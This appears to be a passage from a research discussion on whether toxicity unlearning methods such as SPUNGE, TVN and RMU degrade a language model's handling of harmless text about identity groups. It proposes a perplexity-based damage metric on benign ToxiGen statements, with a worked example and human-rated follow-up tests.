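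These studies predate SPUNGE and didn't test TVN or RMU, but the same mechanism could affect both methods. A task vector from toxic texts about Muslims also contains whatever makes a model write about Muslims at all. RMU could make a model worse at handling harmless text about Muslims, just as it made models worse at the harmless subjects closest to hazardous knowledge.

Recent work on toxicity gives little direct evidence. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that REPO raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity on toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8 and left it largely unchanged on harmless ones. This shows that unlearning can be selective, but the harmless continuations follow Wikipedia sentences on many subjects. Like Atil and colleagues, they measured general ability with MMLU, which would be unlikely to reveal a problem limited to one group. Sondej and colleagues built a better retain set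 for their work on abusive answers, pairing every harmful example with a harmless one that has the same prompt or context. Such a set for each ToxiGen group would teach the model to separate the hostility from the subject.

The benign half of ToxiGen could serve as a test. An engineer would take human-rated harmless statements about each of the 13 groups, and similar statements that mention no group as a control. The extra damage for group g is the rise in log-perplexity on its statements minus the rise on the control:

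D_g = log(PPL_after / PPL_before) on group g − log(PPL_after / PPL_before) on the control

If perplexity rises from 20 to 30 on statements about Muslims and from 15 to 16.5 on the ordinary control text, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.1. D_g is then log(1.5/1.1), or 0.31, so the ratio for this group is 36% higher than for the control. Comparing D_g for the five groups in SPUNGE's forget set with D_g for the other eight would show whether the damage is greater for the groups used in unlearning.

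Perplexity doesn't measure whether the model changes the subject, so the engineer should also have the model continue each statement several times. Human raters would judge whether each continuation makes sense, is still about the group and is free of hostility. Simple factual questions about each group would test the model's knowledge, and harmless text in African American English would test how it handles dialect. Running the same test on the five separate models would show whether any damage occurred before the merge.
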